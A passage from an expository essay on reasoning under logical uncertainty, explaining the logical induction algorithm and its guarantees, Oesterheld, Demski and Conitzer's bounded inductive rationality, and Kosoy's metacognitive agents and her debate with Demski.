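The proof that logical inductors exist gives an algorithm that combines all efficient traders into one and then searches for prices at which the combined trader can't profit.

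1. List the traders. There is no general way to recognise an efficient program, so the algorithm lists every pairing of a program with a time limit that grows as a power of n. If the program has not produced a valid strategy when its time runs out, it makes no trades that day. The trader in position k on the list starts trading on day k.
2. Give them budgets. A copy of the trader with budget b has to shrink any order that could take its losses beyond b in some world that still counts. Nobody knows beforehand how much a successful trader needs to risk, so there is a copy for every whole-number budget.
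3. Add them up. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b). The weights fall so fast that the combined trader can never lose more than 2.
4. Set the prices so that the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) on day n in any world.

The weights can be very small, as long as they are above zero. Suppose the copy of trader 10 with a budget of 5 exploits the market. Its weight is 2^(−15), or 1/32,768. When it has gained a million, it has contributed about 30.5 to the combined trader, and all the other copies together can have lost at most 2. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the combined trader does too.

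The fourth step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Any list of prices can be adjusted by adding to each price the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at those prices, counting sales as negative, and then moving any result outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end. This adjustment is continuous, so by the theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares that cost 1 and sells only shares that cost 0. Neither trade can make a profit in any world.

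The calculation is easy with a single statement. If the combined trader would buy 0.3 − p shares at price p, the adjusted price is 0.3 whatever p is, and at 0.3 the trader makes no trade. If it would buy half a share at any price, the price rises to 1.

The exact solution may not consist of fractions, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one that keeps the combined trader's possible gain on day n at or below 2^(−n). Over all days, these gains add up to no more than 1. The combined trader therefore can't exploit the market, so no efficient trader can either.

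The limit on gains holds even in worlds that contradict what the prover has published. Proofs affect prices only through the traders' budgets, apart from theorems that the traders work out for themselves. When the prover publishes φ, traders who sold φ can bet less and those who bought it can bet more.

We can also think of the prover as a trader with unlimited money. It buys any theorem priced below 1 and sells any refuted statement priced above 0. Unlimited money would normally let a trader distort every price, but the prover does no harm because it never reverses a decision, and its trades only move money from those who bet against a theorem to those who bet on it.

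In this market, evidence and prediction differ only by degree. A proof fixes a statement's price permanently. A trader who buys simple statements because they have often turned out to be true also provides some evidence, but other traders can outbid that trader. A participant with unlimited money could even keep the prices of certain statements from falling below 0.05, as long as the prover isn't in the same market. If the prover were there and refuted one of those statements, the two would bid against each other endlessly.

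Such a market might also price questions that have no proofs, like philosophical ones, if strong intuitions took over part of the prover's role. I find this less convincing than the mathematical case, because two people who began with different intuitions could end up with different prices, and nothing outside the market would show who was right.

### Why a remote digit of π costs 1/10

Suppose we want a price for the statement that some remote decimal digit of π is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues choose the positions with the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its usual form, it gives the 3rd, 7th and 61st digits for n = 1, 2 and 3, and the digit in position 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3 for n = 4. Each statement is resolvable and fits on one line, but the prover can take an enormous number of days to settle it. The example needs such remote digits because an efficient trader can calculate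 the nth digit by day n, so prices of statements about the nth digit must approach 0 or 1.

Suppose new statements about the remote digits keep appearing at a price of 0.08. A trader can buy one, wait until the prover settles it, and then buy the next one at that price. If one in ten of these digits is a 7, a thousand purchases cost 80 and bring in about 100. The trader's total profit can therefore grow without limit, even though it never holds more than one unsettled share. If the price keeps returning to 0.12, a similar trader can profit by selling. The price of the nth statement on day n must therefore converge to 1/10. Each statement's own price moves to 0 or 1 later, when the prover settles it.

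The theorem behind this example requires the proportion of true statements to approach 1/10 in the whole sequence and in every infinite selection that an efficient method could make from it, even a method that uses the market's prices. Otherwise a trader could pick out digits more likely to be 7s, and 1/10 would be the wrong price for them. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the remote digits of π meet this condition.

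The example also shows how long a trader may have to wait. After buying the statement for n = 4, it can't buy another share until the prover has settled a digit whose position is too large a number for any computer to write out. Its profits can grow without limit only because the market runs for infinitely many days.

### Patience without limit

The definition of exploitation contains no discount factor, so a gain counts in full whether it comes tomorrow or in 10^100 days. The budgets limit how much a trader can lose, but not how long its money can be tied up. For a buyer with a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a bet on a digit with a one in ten chance of paying 1 is worth at least 0.08 only if the answer comes within 22 days.

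For the same reason, a market that used discounted values as its prices would fail the test. Suppose an efficient program outputs a new theorem every day, and the prover takes a hundred more days to prove each one. With γ = 0.99, each new theorem would cost 0.37. A trader could repeatedly buy one and wait for its proof before buying another, gaining 0.63 every hundred days and never having more than 0.37 at risk. A logical inductor's price for the newest theorem would approach 1.

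Discounting the traders' profits as well would not help. A trader who gains 0.50 every day forever gains at most 50 in total after discounting when γ is 0.99. The market could then price "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever without giving that trader unlimited profit. The test can detect a small, permanent mistake only because it counts distant profits in full.

Discounting also affects how prices move. Under conditions that Garrabrant and colleagues spell out, the price of the nth statement in an efficiently computable sequence approaches the price expected at a given later date, judging by today's market, so nobody should expect it to rise or fall. The price of a discounted claim, by contrast, rises by about one per cent a day on average when γ is 0.99, because its holder has one day less to wait.

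### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems apply to every logical inductor, not only the one the algorithm produces. They assume that the theory is consistent and that the prover's list eventually rules out exactly the worlds that conflict with the theory.

The first guarantee is that each statement's price converges. If a price fell below 0.40 and rose above 0.60 infinitely often, a trader could keep buying a share at the low price and selling it at the high one. It would gain at least 0.20 each time and never hold more than one share.

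The limits are also coherent. Every theorem has a limit of 1, every refutable statement has a limit of 0, and together the limits form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory. A coherent reasoner has to start from such a distribution, but a logical inductor only approaches one, and its prices on any given day may be far from coherent. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine that on day 17 "φ and ψ" is priced at 0.12 and ψ alone at 0.01. The usual formula for conditional probability divides the first price by the second, which would give φ a probability of 1,200 per cent given ψ, so they cap conditional probabilities at 100 per cent.

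#### Patterns that come before proofs

A reasoner could easily achieve convergence in the limit by pricing every statement at 0 and changing the price to 1 when the prover proves it. The more interesting results concern prices that become accurate long before the proofs are found.

If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though the theory has no general proof of this. Running the program on any single input proves that its output for that input is 0, 1 or 2. The traders detect that these statements keep turning out to be true, and once n is large enough, the statement about input n is priced near 1 by day n, even if running the program on that input would take until day 2^n. The paper compares this to the English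 mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose formulas often came without proofs.

A similar result holds for statements that exclude one another. Suppose an efficient program writes down a group of statements each day, and the theory proves that exactly one statement in each group is true. Then the total of the prices in the newest group approaches 1, even if nobody can tell yet which statement is true. For a sequence of ever more remote primes, the prices of the four statements that the last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9 would eventually add up to about 1. This is roughly how the robot with ten seconds to guess a digit should reason, though the theorem gives no date by which the total must be close to 1.

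#### Calibration

Good forecasters are calibrated, which means that about 80 per cent of the statements to which they give a probability of 0.8 turn out to be true. Logical induction has a similar property for any efficiently generated sequence of statements that the theory can each prove or refute, with the nth statement priced on day n. Suppose infinitely many of these statements are priced at about 0.80. If the proportion of them that are true converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. If it does not converge, it still returns to about 80 per cent infinitely often.

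In the second case, the prices can at times be far from the proportion of statements that are true. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every statement in a cluster says that the same remote digit of π is even, so they are all true or all false. If the digit is unpredictable, the right price for each is 1/2. But the latest cluster contains at least 90 per cent of the statements so far, so at the end of each cluster the proportion of true statements is either at least 90 per cent or at most 10 per cent, although all were priced at about 0.50. The average error on a selection of statements does go to zero if an efficient program can determine how earlier statements in the selection turned out before the market prices the next one.

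#### Statements that no proof will settle

For an independent statement, the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1. It can't be 0, because a trader with a total of 1 to spend could then exploit the market. The trader would pay at most 0.50 for a share when the price fell below 1/2, at most 0.25 for another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. As the price went to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares without ever spending more than 1. The prover never refutes the statement, so there are always worlds in which all these shares are worth 1. A similar trader who sells shares keeps the price from going to 1.

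Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of an independent statement has a limit of at least C × 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes the statement down and C is a constant for the whole market. The guaranteed minimum is therefore lower for more complicated statements, and it halves with each extra bit of k.

The consistency of Peano arithmetic is one such statement for a prover that works in Peano arithmetic. The two kinds of discounted claim give it values of 0 and 1, but the price of a share in it has a limit somewhere in between. Critics object to pricing a bet that no event will settle. Prices are much more definite for bounded versions of the question. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no contradiction has a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1. Similarly, if a program never halts but the theory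 can't prove this, the price of "it halts" stays positive, while the price of "it halts within f(n) steps" goes to 0.

A logical inductor's price for a general claim does not always approach 1 as one verifies more and more of its instances. Gödel expected the probability of his proposition about the digits of π to approach 1 in this way, and Gaifman made it a general requirement in 1964. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can meet this requirement for every general claim and also be coherent in the limit. They gave up the requirement to keep computability and coherence in the limit.

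### The price of these guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every logical inductor over a theory that can describe arbitrary computations, no program can calculate how long one has to wait for good prices. Suppose a program could take any statement φ and any margin ε, and name a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ were a theorem. One could then run two searches side by side.

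1. Look for a proof of φ. This search succeeds if φ is a theorem.
2. Try smaller and smaller margins, and look for a day after the one named on which the price is 1 − ε or less. This search succeeds if φ is not a theorem, because its price then has a limit below 1. It can't succeed if φ is a theorem.

One of the searches would always succeed, so anyone could find out whether any statement was a theorem. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can do this. Discounted value avoids this problem because a search of fixed length is enough to estimate γ^τ.

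The guarantees also don't cover any particular day. If someone took a logical inductor and set all its prices to 0 on day 23, the result would still be a logical inductor. The same is true of any change to finitely many days, since the market can lose only a finite amount on them. I think this is the criterion's most serious weakness for a robot that must act on day 23, because the criterion rules out only endless mistakes, and a single mistake can easily lose the robot its cookie.

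The criterion also does not determine a unique set of prices. The algorithm works with any order of traders, and gives the most weight to those near the top of the list. Two logical inductors must eventually agree about every theorem, but their prices for an independent statement can converge to different limits.

Running the algorithm takes an enormous amount of computation. To test one list of prices, it has to check every combination of truth values for the statements the combined trader trades in. Forty statements have about a trillion combinations, and the algorithm may have to test a vast number of lists before it finds one that works. New traders also join every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every computable hypothesis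 about a sequence of observations. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method in full, but the idea of combining many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is common in statistics.

Restricting the market to simpler traders, such as those whose running time grows in proportion to n, would reduce the computation needed. The same construction would work, but the prices would reflect only the patterns that these traders could find. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest choosing a small set of traders for a limited subject and finding approximately stable prices with standard numerical methods. In 2016 they left open whether this would work in practice.

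Even a fast logical inductor might be hard to understand. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that the way it updates its beliefs is not very transparent. A price changes because thousands of traders have gained or lost money, and the change comes without a reason that a mathematician could check.

The framework is still used as a theoretical model. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, applies it to programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When FairBot can only search proofs up to a certain length and doesn't find one, it treats an opponent that seems likely to cooperate the same as one that doesn't. Levine presents a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates"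 as a way to assign a degree of confidence while the search continues. In Kosoy's game, where the run can end at any step, a program could base its current answer on such a price, but nothing would guarantee that the price was accurate when the run ended.

A program in that position would also do better to spend its time on its opponent than on unrelated parts of arithmetic. The algorithm can't concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture when a decision depends on it, or stop once the price is good enough to act on, as Horvitz and Klein's reasoner can. Garrabrant and colleagues list this problem as open. They imagine a separate decision-making program that consults a partly trained logical inductor to learn which other facts are likely to bear on the conjecture, and sometimes decides to train the inductor further.

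## Learning the worth of decisions instead of statements

The robot with ten seconds to guess a digit is trying to earn a cookie, and a credence in "the trillionth prime ends in 7" is useful to it only for choosing a guess. One could therefore try to evaluate the guesses directly, without assigning probabilities to the statements. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does this for an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. The agent estimates the reward from each choice before making it, then learns from the reward it receives.

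A more obvious plan, choosing the action with the highest expected reward according to a logical inductor's prices, requires a price for "I would get a cookie if I answered 7" even when the robot answers 3. No payment ever tests such a price. An agent that sometimes acted at random would eventually test every such price, but Oesterheld and his co-authors don't want rationality to require random action.

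### Promises and tests

In each round the agent sees a finite list of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The next list may depend on the agent's earlier choices. The theory does not define rewards for the options the agent did not pick.

The agent announces an estimate of the reward along with its choice. It can also consult a set of hypotheses, which are rules that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for taking it, such as "take the bet on the digit; it will pay 0.49". The set could contain all programs of a certain size or, as in most of the theorems, all programs that run within a time limit set for each round.

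Oesterheld and colleagues impose two conditions.

1. The agent must not overestimate for ever. Add up its estimates minus its rewards over the first T rounds and divide by T. In the limit, the result must be at most 0.
2. The agent must test hypotheses that promise more than it expects. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent has to follow its recommendation in infinitely many rounds and keep a record of the rewards minus the promises. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

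An agent that meets both conditions is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses, and an agent that always estimates 1 never has to test anything, because no promise can be higher. Meeting both requires the agent's estimates to keep up with every reliable promise and its rewards to keep up with its estimates.

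The promises fix a flaw in plain trial and error. Suppose the agent picks a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. One policy picks the highest number. Another picks the lowest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the highest. An agent that tried the first policy only on lists with nothing above 0.5, and the second only on the other lists, would see the second earn more. With promises, the first policy can promise the highest number on each list and always deliver it, so the agent can't reject it forever, whichever rounds it uses for testing.

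### A bet on the digits of π

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in each round t. One pays the binary digit of π in position 2^t, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays a known amount x that changes from round to round. By round 60, the position is a nineteen-digit number. Assume that no method fast enough for the agent predicts these digits better than a coin toss.

1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. Its record is 0 however often the agent tests it, so the agent can't go on rejecting it. From some round on, the agent's estimate is at least x.
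2. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The tests pay 0.5 on average, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test. From some round on, the agent's estimate is also at least 0.49. The same argument works for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, which pushes the estimate up to at least 0.5 in the limit.
3. The agent's estimate therefore ends up at or above the larger of x and 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate for ever, it has to earn that much on average.
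4. It can earn that much only by taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure payment when x is above 0.5, with exceptions in a vanishing share of rounds.

If the sure payments are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this policy earns 0.625 per round. Always taking the digit earns 0.5, and so does always taking the sure payment.

The agent never needs a probability that a digit is 1. When the sure payment is 0.9, its estimate is about 0.9, which contains no information about the digit. An observer who watched for long enough could still infer a credence of 1/2 from the payment at which the agent switches. That credence applies only to the series of digits as a whole, because the two conditions allow the agent any choice in a single round.

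### An auction among the hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis starts with no wealth and gets a small allowance every round. It bids either the reward it promises or all its wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

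In a round of the π bet where the sure payment is 0.4, a hypothesis that promises 0.9 from the digit wins the auction if it can afford its bid, and then loses 0.4 on average. After a few such rounds it has little left to bid, whatever it promises. The hypothesis that promises 0.49 then starts to win, and gains 0.01 on average each time.

The agent can't overestimate forever, because the only money that enters the auction is rewards and allowances. No hypothesis can spend more than it has, so in total, the winning bids can exceed the rewards by at most the allowances. The allowances shrink over time so that their average per round goes to zero.

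The second condition holds because each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit. If a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid, it must have been too poor to bid what it promised, so its wealth is below 1. If this still happens after its allowances have added up to a million, it has lost nearly a million in the rounds it won, which are the rounds that test it.

The speed depends on the allowance. The paper's example gives hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. After a thousand rounds, the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most about 0.012 per round on average, but hypothesis 10 would need about 3 × 10^21 rounds to accumulate an allowance of 0.5. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also satisfies the conditions of the proof, and hypothesis 10 then accumulates 0.5 in about 660 rounds. However, the limit on average overestimation after a thousand rounds rises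 to about 0.10. A designer who wants good hypotheses to be considered early therefore has to accept poorer estimates in the meantime.

The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it consults, though the extra factor can grow arbitrarily slowly. Some extra time is unavoidable if the agent faces real choices and infinitely often estimates its reward at less than 1. Otherwise a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, so the agent would never test it.

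Running the auction takes far less computation than running a logical inductor because it produces one estimate per round instead of a price for every statement. It needs only the bids of the hypotheses that have entered so far and one comparison among them.

### Pseudorandom lotteries

The π bet is an instance of a general theorem. Suppose one option in each round is a lottery whose average payoff an efficient program can calculate. The payoffs may all be fixed in advance, like digits of π, but they must be unpredictable, meaning that whenever a program within a given time limit selects infinitely many rounds beforehand, the payoffs in those rounds average out to the calculated value. A BRIA that runs within the same time limit then earns at least that value on average, or more if other options are better.

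The agent has to run within the limit because it chooses the rounds for its own tests. If it could predict the digits, it could restrict its tests of the hypothesis that promises 0.49 to rounds where the digit was 0. That hypothesis would then build up a bad record even though its promise was fair.

For the robot, the lottery could be a guess at the last digit of a very large prime, with a new prime in every round. If no fast method predicts the digits, a guess of 7 is right a quarter of the time. The robot will learn to choose the guess over a guaranteed fifth of a cookie, but would rather have a guaranteed third. A logical inductor reaches a price of 1/10 for each possible value of a distant decimal digit of π under a similar assumption of unpredictability.

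A companion theorem shows that if an efficient program can find an option guaranteed to pay at least some amount, and can calculate that amount, the agent earns at least that much on average. So nobody can keep extracting money from a BRIA that could always have taken a sure payment instead.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that learns over a series of decisions. They do not offer a theory of the odds at which to bet on a single conjecture, such as Goldbach's, and they state that "such a theory cannot exist". They leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would make the agent's estimates coherent, as a logical inductor's prices are in the limit.

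### Prompt payment and no discount

In this theory, the agent only needs to see the reward of the option it chose. It never has to learn what reward the other options would have given or whether any statement is true. But the reward has to come promptly, because the auction adds it to the winner's wealth before the next round. In the π bet, someone with more computing power than the agent must know the digit in position 2^t in time to pay out. The theory therefore doesn't cover a claim that pays only when a proof appears, perhaps a century from now.

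Discounted reward could be made to fit the theory when a fast computer can run through the prover's schedule ahead of time. An umpire could run the finite search that estimates γ^τ and pay the agent the result at once. Over a long series of statements whose proof dates were unpredictable but whose average discounted value was known, the agent would learn to take such claims whenever they were worth more than the alternative. The discount would then be part of the reward, so the theory would not have to change.

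The theory does not include discounting. A BRIA chooses only for the reward in the current round, as if the discount factor γ were 0. Suppose it can either take 0.5 and face the same choice in the next round, or take 0.6 and then spend a round in which the only option pays 0.1 before the choice returns. A BRIA learns to take the 0.6 and averages 0.35 per round, although it could have had 0.5 in every round. An agent that counted later rounds with γ above 0.25 would take the 0.5. Extending the theory to plans with several steps is an open problem.

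The theory's criteria, however, cover the agent's whole record without discounting. Both conditions concern the limit, so an agent can satisfy them whatever it does in the first thousand rounds. If rewards lost one per cent of their value with each round, the first 459 rounds would account for 99 per cent of the total, but the theory guarantees nothing about the agent's behaviour in those rounds. Logical induction has the same weakness.

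### When the reward depends on the chooser

Not using the rewards of untaken options also avoids a paradox. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this same problem and 0 if it chooses B. A logically omniscient agent that was going to choose A would know that B would give 1, and would choose B instead. If it was going to choose B, it would know that B would give 0, and would choose A. No deterministic agent can know the rewards of both options and choose the better one.

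A BRIA that faces this offer repeatedly has no such difficulty. The hypothesis "take A, it pays 0.5" is correct every time, so the agent ends up taking A in nearly every round without calculating what B would have paid.

Most theories of learning from rewards use a different standard, regret, which is the gap between what the agent earned and what the best option would have earned. On this offer, an agent that always takes A has a regret of 0.5 in every round, and it can't lower that without choosing randomly. Even when an agent can choose randomly, low regret can be a bad aim. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an offer in which the first option pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent chooses it, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes the second earns 0.25 with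 no regret.

Other agents are the most common source of rewards that depend on the chooser. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the earlier payoffs divided by 5 so that they lie between 0 and 1, mutual cooperation pays each player 0.6, mutual defection pays each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1. The paper proves that two BRIAs can settle into almost any pattern that gives each player more than it could secure alone (0.2 in this game). Cooperation in about nine rounds out of ten is one such pattern.

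Such a pattern is stable because of when the players run their tests. Both players estimate a reward of 0.5, and they average at least 0.54 if they cooperate in nine rounds out of ten. Each player has to test a hypothesis that recommends defecting with an estimated reward of 1, because that is more than 0.5. In the paper's construction, the players coordinate so that the opponent always defects during a test. The tester then receives only 0.2, and the hypothesis builds up a very poor record, though it might have been right in any of the other rounds. The second condition allows this because it doesn't specify which rounds the agent must use for tests. Two BRIAs can also spend nearly all their time defecting, and the theory doesn't predict which will happen.

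### An agent connected to a computer

Oesterheld's auction gives every entered hypothesis computing time in every round, whether or not the hypothesis is useful. In 2019, Kosoy proposed that the agent should decide what to compute, an idea she called Turing reinforcement learning. It came up in the same exchange with Demski as the game between programs that may stop at any step.

Kosoy's agent learns from rewards in the usual way, but it can also ask a computer to run any program for a limited time and observe the output. It assumes from the start that the same program always gives the same answer. Its hypotheses about the world can mention programs, as in "this machine behaves like program P", and can leave the rest of the world undescribed. The agent can postpone running P until the answer is worth the time, whereas an ordinary learner's list of hypotheses fixes how much computing it does.

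The advantage appears when the simplest description of something is slow to use. Kosoy's general case has four parts.

1. The world follows a short program P1. Because P1 is short, the agent needs few observations to find it.
2. P1 is slow, so its answers tend to arrive too late to earn anything.
3. A much longer program P2 always gives the same answers quickly. Because P2 is long, learning it from the world alone would take a huge number of observations.
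4. In its spare time, the agent runs programs and learns that P1 and P2 agree. It combines this with what it knows about the world, and from then on it uses P2.

Suppose a machine shows an odd number and gives a reward if the agent correctly says within a second whether it is prime. The agent can guess this rule after a few rounds. The short program for testing whether a number is prime tries every possible divisor up to the square root, which takes billions of divisions for a twenty-digit number. A somewhat longer program divides 2^n by n, using repeated squaring to keep the numbers small, and outputs "prime" if the remainder is 2. This takes a tiny fraction of a second. Between rounds, the agent can run both programs on small numbers and see that they agree.

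The two programs agree on every odd number from 3 to 339, but at 341, which is 11 × 31, the fast program gives the wrong answer. An agent that learns from examples can easily come to believe a false equation between programs, which a prover would never have listed. Below a million, the fast program is wrong on about 245 of the 500,000 odd numbers, so an agent that trusts it still collects nearly every payment. The belief is still a mistake for someone who wants to know whether the two programs are equivalent.

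Kosoy hoped for a guarantee that the agent can exploit any combination of a mathematical fact and a fact about the world, given enough program runs to learn the first and enough observations to learn the second. The number of runs needed would depend on the complexity of the mathematical fact, and the number of observations on the complexity of the fact about the world. She called the idea "rather half-baked" and said she had not worked out the details.

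### What has followed since 2019

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 overview of her research programme, Kosoy renames the idea "metacognitive agents" because the old name suggested that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Most theories of reinforcement learning assume this, but she wanted to allow for mistakes with permanent consequences. Running a program rarely does lasting harm, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about programs by trial and error, then use them to plan in a world where trial and error is dangerous.

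The overview also states the central difficulty, which is that no program can calculate the outputs of all programs, so every complete hypothesis the agent could use is false. Kosoy therefore works with incomplete hypotheses, in a framework called infra-Bayesianism. Such a hypothesis is roughly a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case. Suppose the agent's hypothesis is only that a program will output 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. A ticket that pays 1 if this happens is worth at least 0.4, and a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't is worth at least 0.3. An agent that can take either one of these tickets or a sure 0.45 takes the sure payment, without settling on one probability.

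Most of the proofs since then concern this framework. Kosoy lists a consistent rule for updating incomplete hypotheses and a regret analysis for one family of repeated choices with unknown payoffs. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a technical review, calls the general guarantees provable for such agents "pretty weak" but concludes that the theory may be getting closer to the problem. The first working agent of this kind appeared in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). It had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learners in an environment to which nobody could assign sensible probabilities. The agent handles only problems in which nothing carries over from one choice to the next, which excludes choosing which programs to run.

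For learning about programs themselves, Kosoy points to older results on finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. A learner can identify an unknown automaton if it can run the machine on any input and receive a counterexample whenever it proposes a wrong description. The number of questions it needs grows only as a power of the number of states. When an agent has to predict outputs, each wrong prediction serves as a counterexample, so the agent makes a limited number of mistakes in total. This is a stronger guarantee than convergence at some unknown time. But automata are much weaker than general programs, and whether this method can support planning is still an open question in the overview.

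Kosoy has since defined an agent that uses what it learns about programs to improve its own learning, and sketched how an agent might cope with irreversible mistakes. None of the results proves the guarantee she described in 2019, that an agent can learn any useful pair of mathematical and physical facts at a rate that matches their complexity.

### Does logic help an agent earn more?

The exchange in which Kosoy proposed her agent began as a disagreement about method. She starts from what an agent should achieve, usually a bound on regret, and asks which algorithms achieve it. These bounds are defined only in terms of rewards, but the algorithms she uses to prove them build models and make predictions, so she can show that prediction helps an agent get more reward. She knows of no similar demonstration that formal logic helps, and said she would be very interested to be proved wrong.

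An agent might need logic for programs that take too much computation to run, since a proof can establish what a program would do without running it. Kosoy doubts that this leads to anything practical that a simpler method couldn't also do. To prepare agents for opponents whose code they can read, she proposes pairing many learners for single games and showing each the other's code. The learners would find out from the results how to reason about code, without being given a theory of proof.

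Demski wants to explain how people estimate the odds of conjectures they can't prove, which mathematicians often do quite well. He regards logical induction as progress because it gave him a standard for doing this well, even though the algorithm is hopelessly slow. He accepts that people can't be doing it that way, so he thinks there is still something to understand. He treats whether a theory improves an agent's rewards as a separate question from whether it helps us understand intelligence.

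Demski also argued that what an agent lacks is often thinking time rather than experience. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess has all the information needed to play perfectly, and should be able to improve a great deal by thinking before the first game. Kosoy answered that the agent must have learned the rules from some sequence of experiences, and that a theory that leaves these out may lead to questions that make no sense. Demski accepted this, but wanted the agent to need only enough experience to learn the rules, not enough to learn to play well.

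Demski suggested that an agent could test ways of reasoning on programs it can run, then apply the methods that work to programs it can't. Kosoy thought the idea had merit and said that her agent would do this without formal logic. Demski agreed that her scheme would capture part of what he wanted and would show how incomplete models help with logical uncertainty.

In a later discussion Demski conceded more. He didn't want to call an agent defective for ignoring logic, and didn't think he could produce a decision problem on which such an agent would do badly. He still claimed that we learn less from a theory that doesn't represent the agent's logical reasoning, since a highly capable agent would presumably reason logically somewhere inside. Demski also co-authored the theory of promises and auctions, which has no logic in it.

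*Is logic epistemically appropriate?* gives a reason to go further in Kosoy's direction. A reasoner whose beliefs must respect logic has to keep up with an endless stream of consequences. The essay suggests that if this causes so much trouble, rational agents may not need beliefs about statements in such rich languages at all. It treats this argument as worth taking seriously but doesn't fully endorse it.

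Kosoy gives four objections to logical induction in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. First, its guarantees concern beliefs, not rewards. Second, they hold only in the limit, and the market learns from whatever theorems the prover happens to publish, which she expects to be astronomically inefficient compared with choosing what to compute. Third, logical induction takes too little account of the computing resources needed. Fourth, it doesn't use what it has learned to improve how it learns. She still allows that logical induction may have a role in her framework, and says it helped move her from complete hypotheses to incomplete ones.

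The first two objections matter most for the robot, because it can't wait for the limit and doesn't need accurate prices on statements that make no difference to its cookie. But Kosoy's alternative doesn't yet give the robot any guarantee either, and the theory of Oesterheld and his co-authors doesn't guarantee anything by a particular date. So far, the case for learning decisions instead of statements is that it is a less demanding goal.

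### Beliefs that change without new evidence

Demski's main objection to Turing reinforcement learning concerns how the agent changes its mind. An agent that follows Bayes' rule revises its beliefs only when it observes something, and Kosoy's agent follows a generalised version of that rule. Demski thinks rationality doesn't require every change of belief to come from an observation. Someone can sleep on a problem and wake up with a firmer view without being able to name anything they learned overnight. The prices of a logical inductor can also change without a new observation.

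Kosoy replied that one can always describe such a change as an update on hidden evidence, and that her agent has evidence of this kind. Someone who looked only at the agent's beliefs about the outside world would see them shift for no apparent reason, when the agent had updated on the output of a program it had just run.

Demski accepted the description but preferred a theory that leaves the hidden source unspecified. The test for a logical inductor does this by counting any way of changing prices as rational if no efficient trader can exploit it indefinitely. Kosoy asked why an agent should care about traders it will never meet. She thought good beliefs matter because they lead to good decisions, so the standard for beliefs should come from the decisions. Demski called this a weakness of his approach. He thought the betting test deserved some trust because it implies so many properties that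 people want for other reasons, and he hoped someone would connect it to practical success.

The auction in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* supplies part of that connection. Its bidders are hypotheses, and like the traders in a logical inductor, each stakes a limited amount of money on its own opinion. They win or lose money according to the rewards the agent receives, so a hypothesis earns nothing for being right about things that never affect a reward.

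Demski then asked whether Kosoy's agent could imitate any reasoner of the kind he had in mind by running it as a program and trusting its output. Kosoy was fairly sure it could. But Demski had pointed out that imitating a reasoner may take far more computation than being one, and she agreed that hypotheses in such an opaque form would be slow to learn and would take a lot of computation to use. She suggested combining opaque programs with parts whose structure the agent can see. Her reply shows that her framework is general enough, but the problem for a bounded reasoner is how much computation the imitation needs, and nobody has calculated that.

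They also disagree about which goals an agent can have. Demski's example was an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button someday. Every day it can reason that tomorrow will do just as well, so it may never press the button. A discount removes this reason to delay, but it also changes the goal, since the original agent didn't care when the button was pressed.

Demski argued that an agent guided by a logical inductor would eventually press the button even without a discount. To keep waiting, it would have to become ever more certain that the button would be pressed later. But if nobody ever presses it, and the theory can't refute "nobody ever presses it", the price of that statement stays above zero. So at some point, pressing the button today must look better than waiting. Kosoy said she would like to see a rigorous theorem. She is sceptical of goals like this one, which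 depend on an unlimited search through future days, and would accept a general theory of rationality that excludes them.

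## Statements that may never be settled: no value, a lower price, or a game

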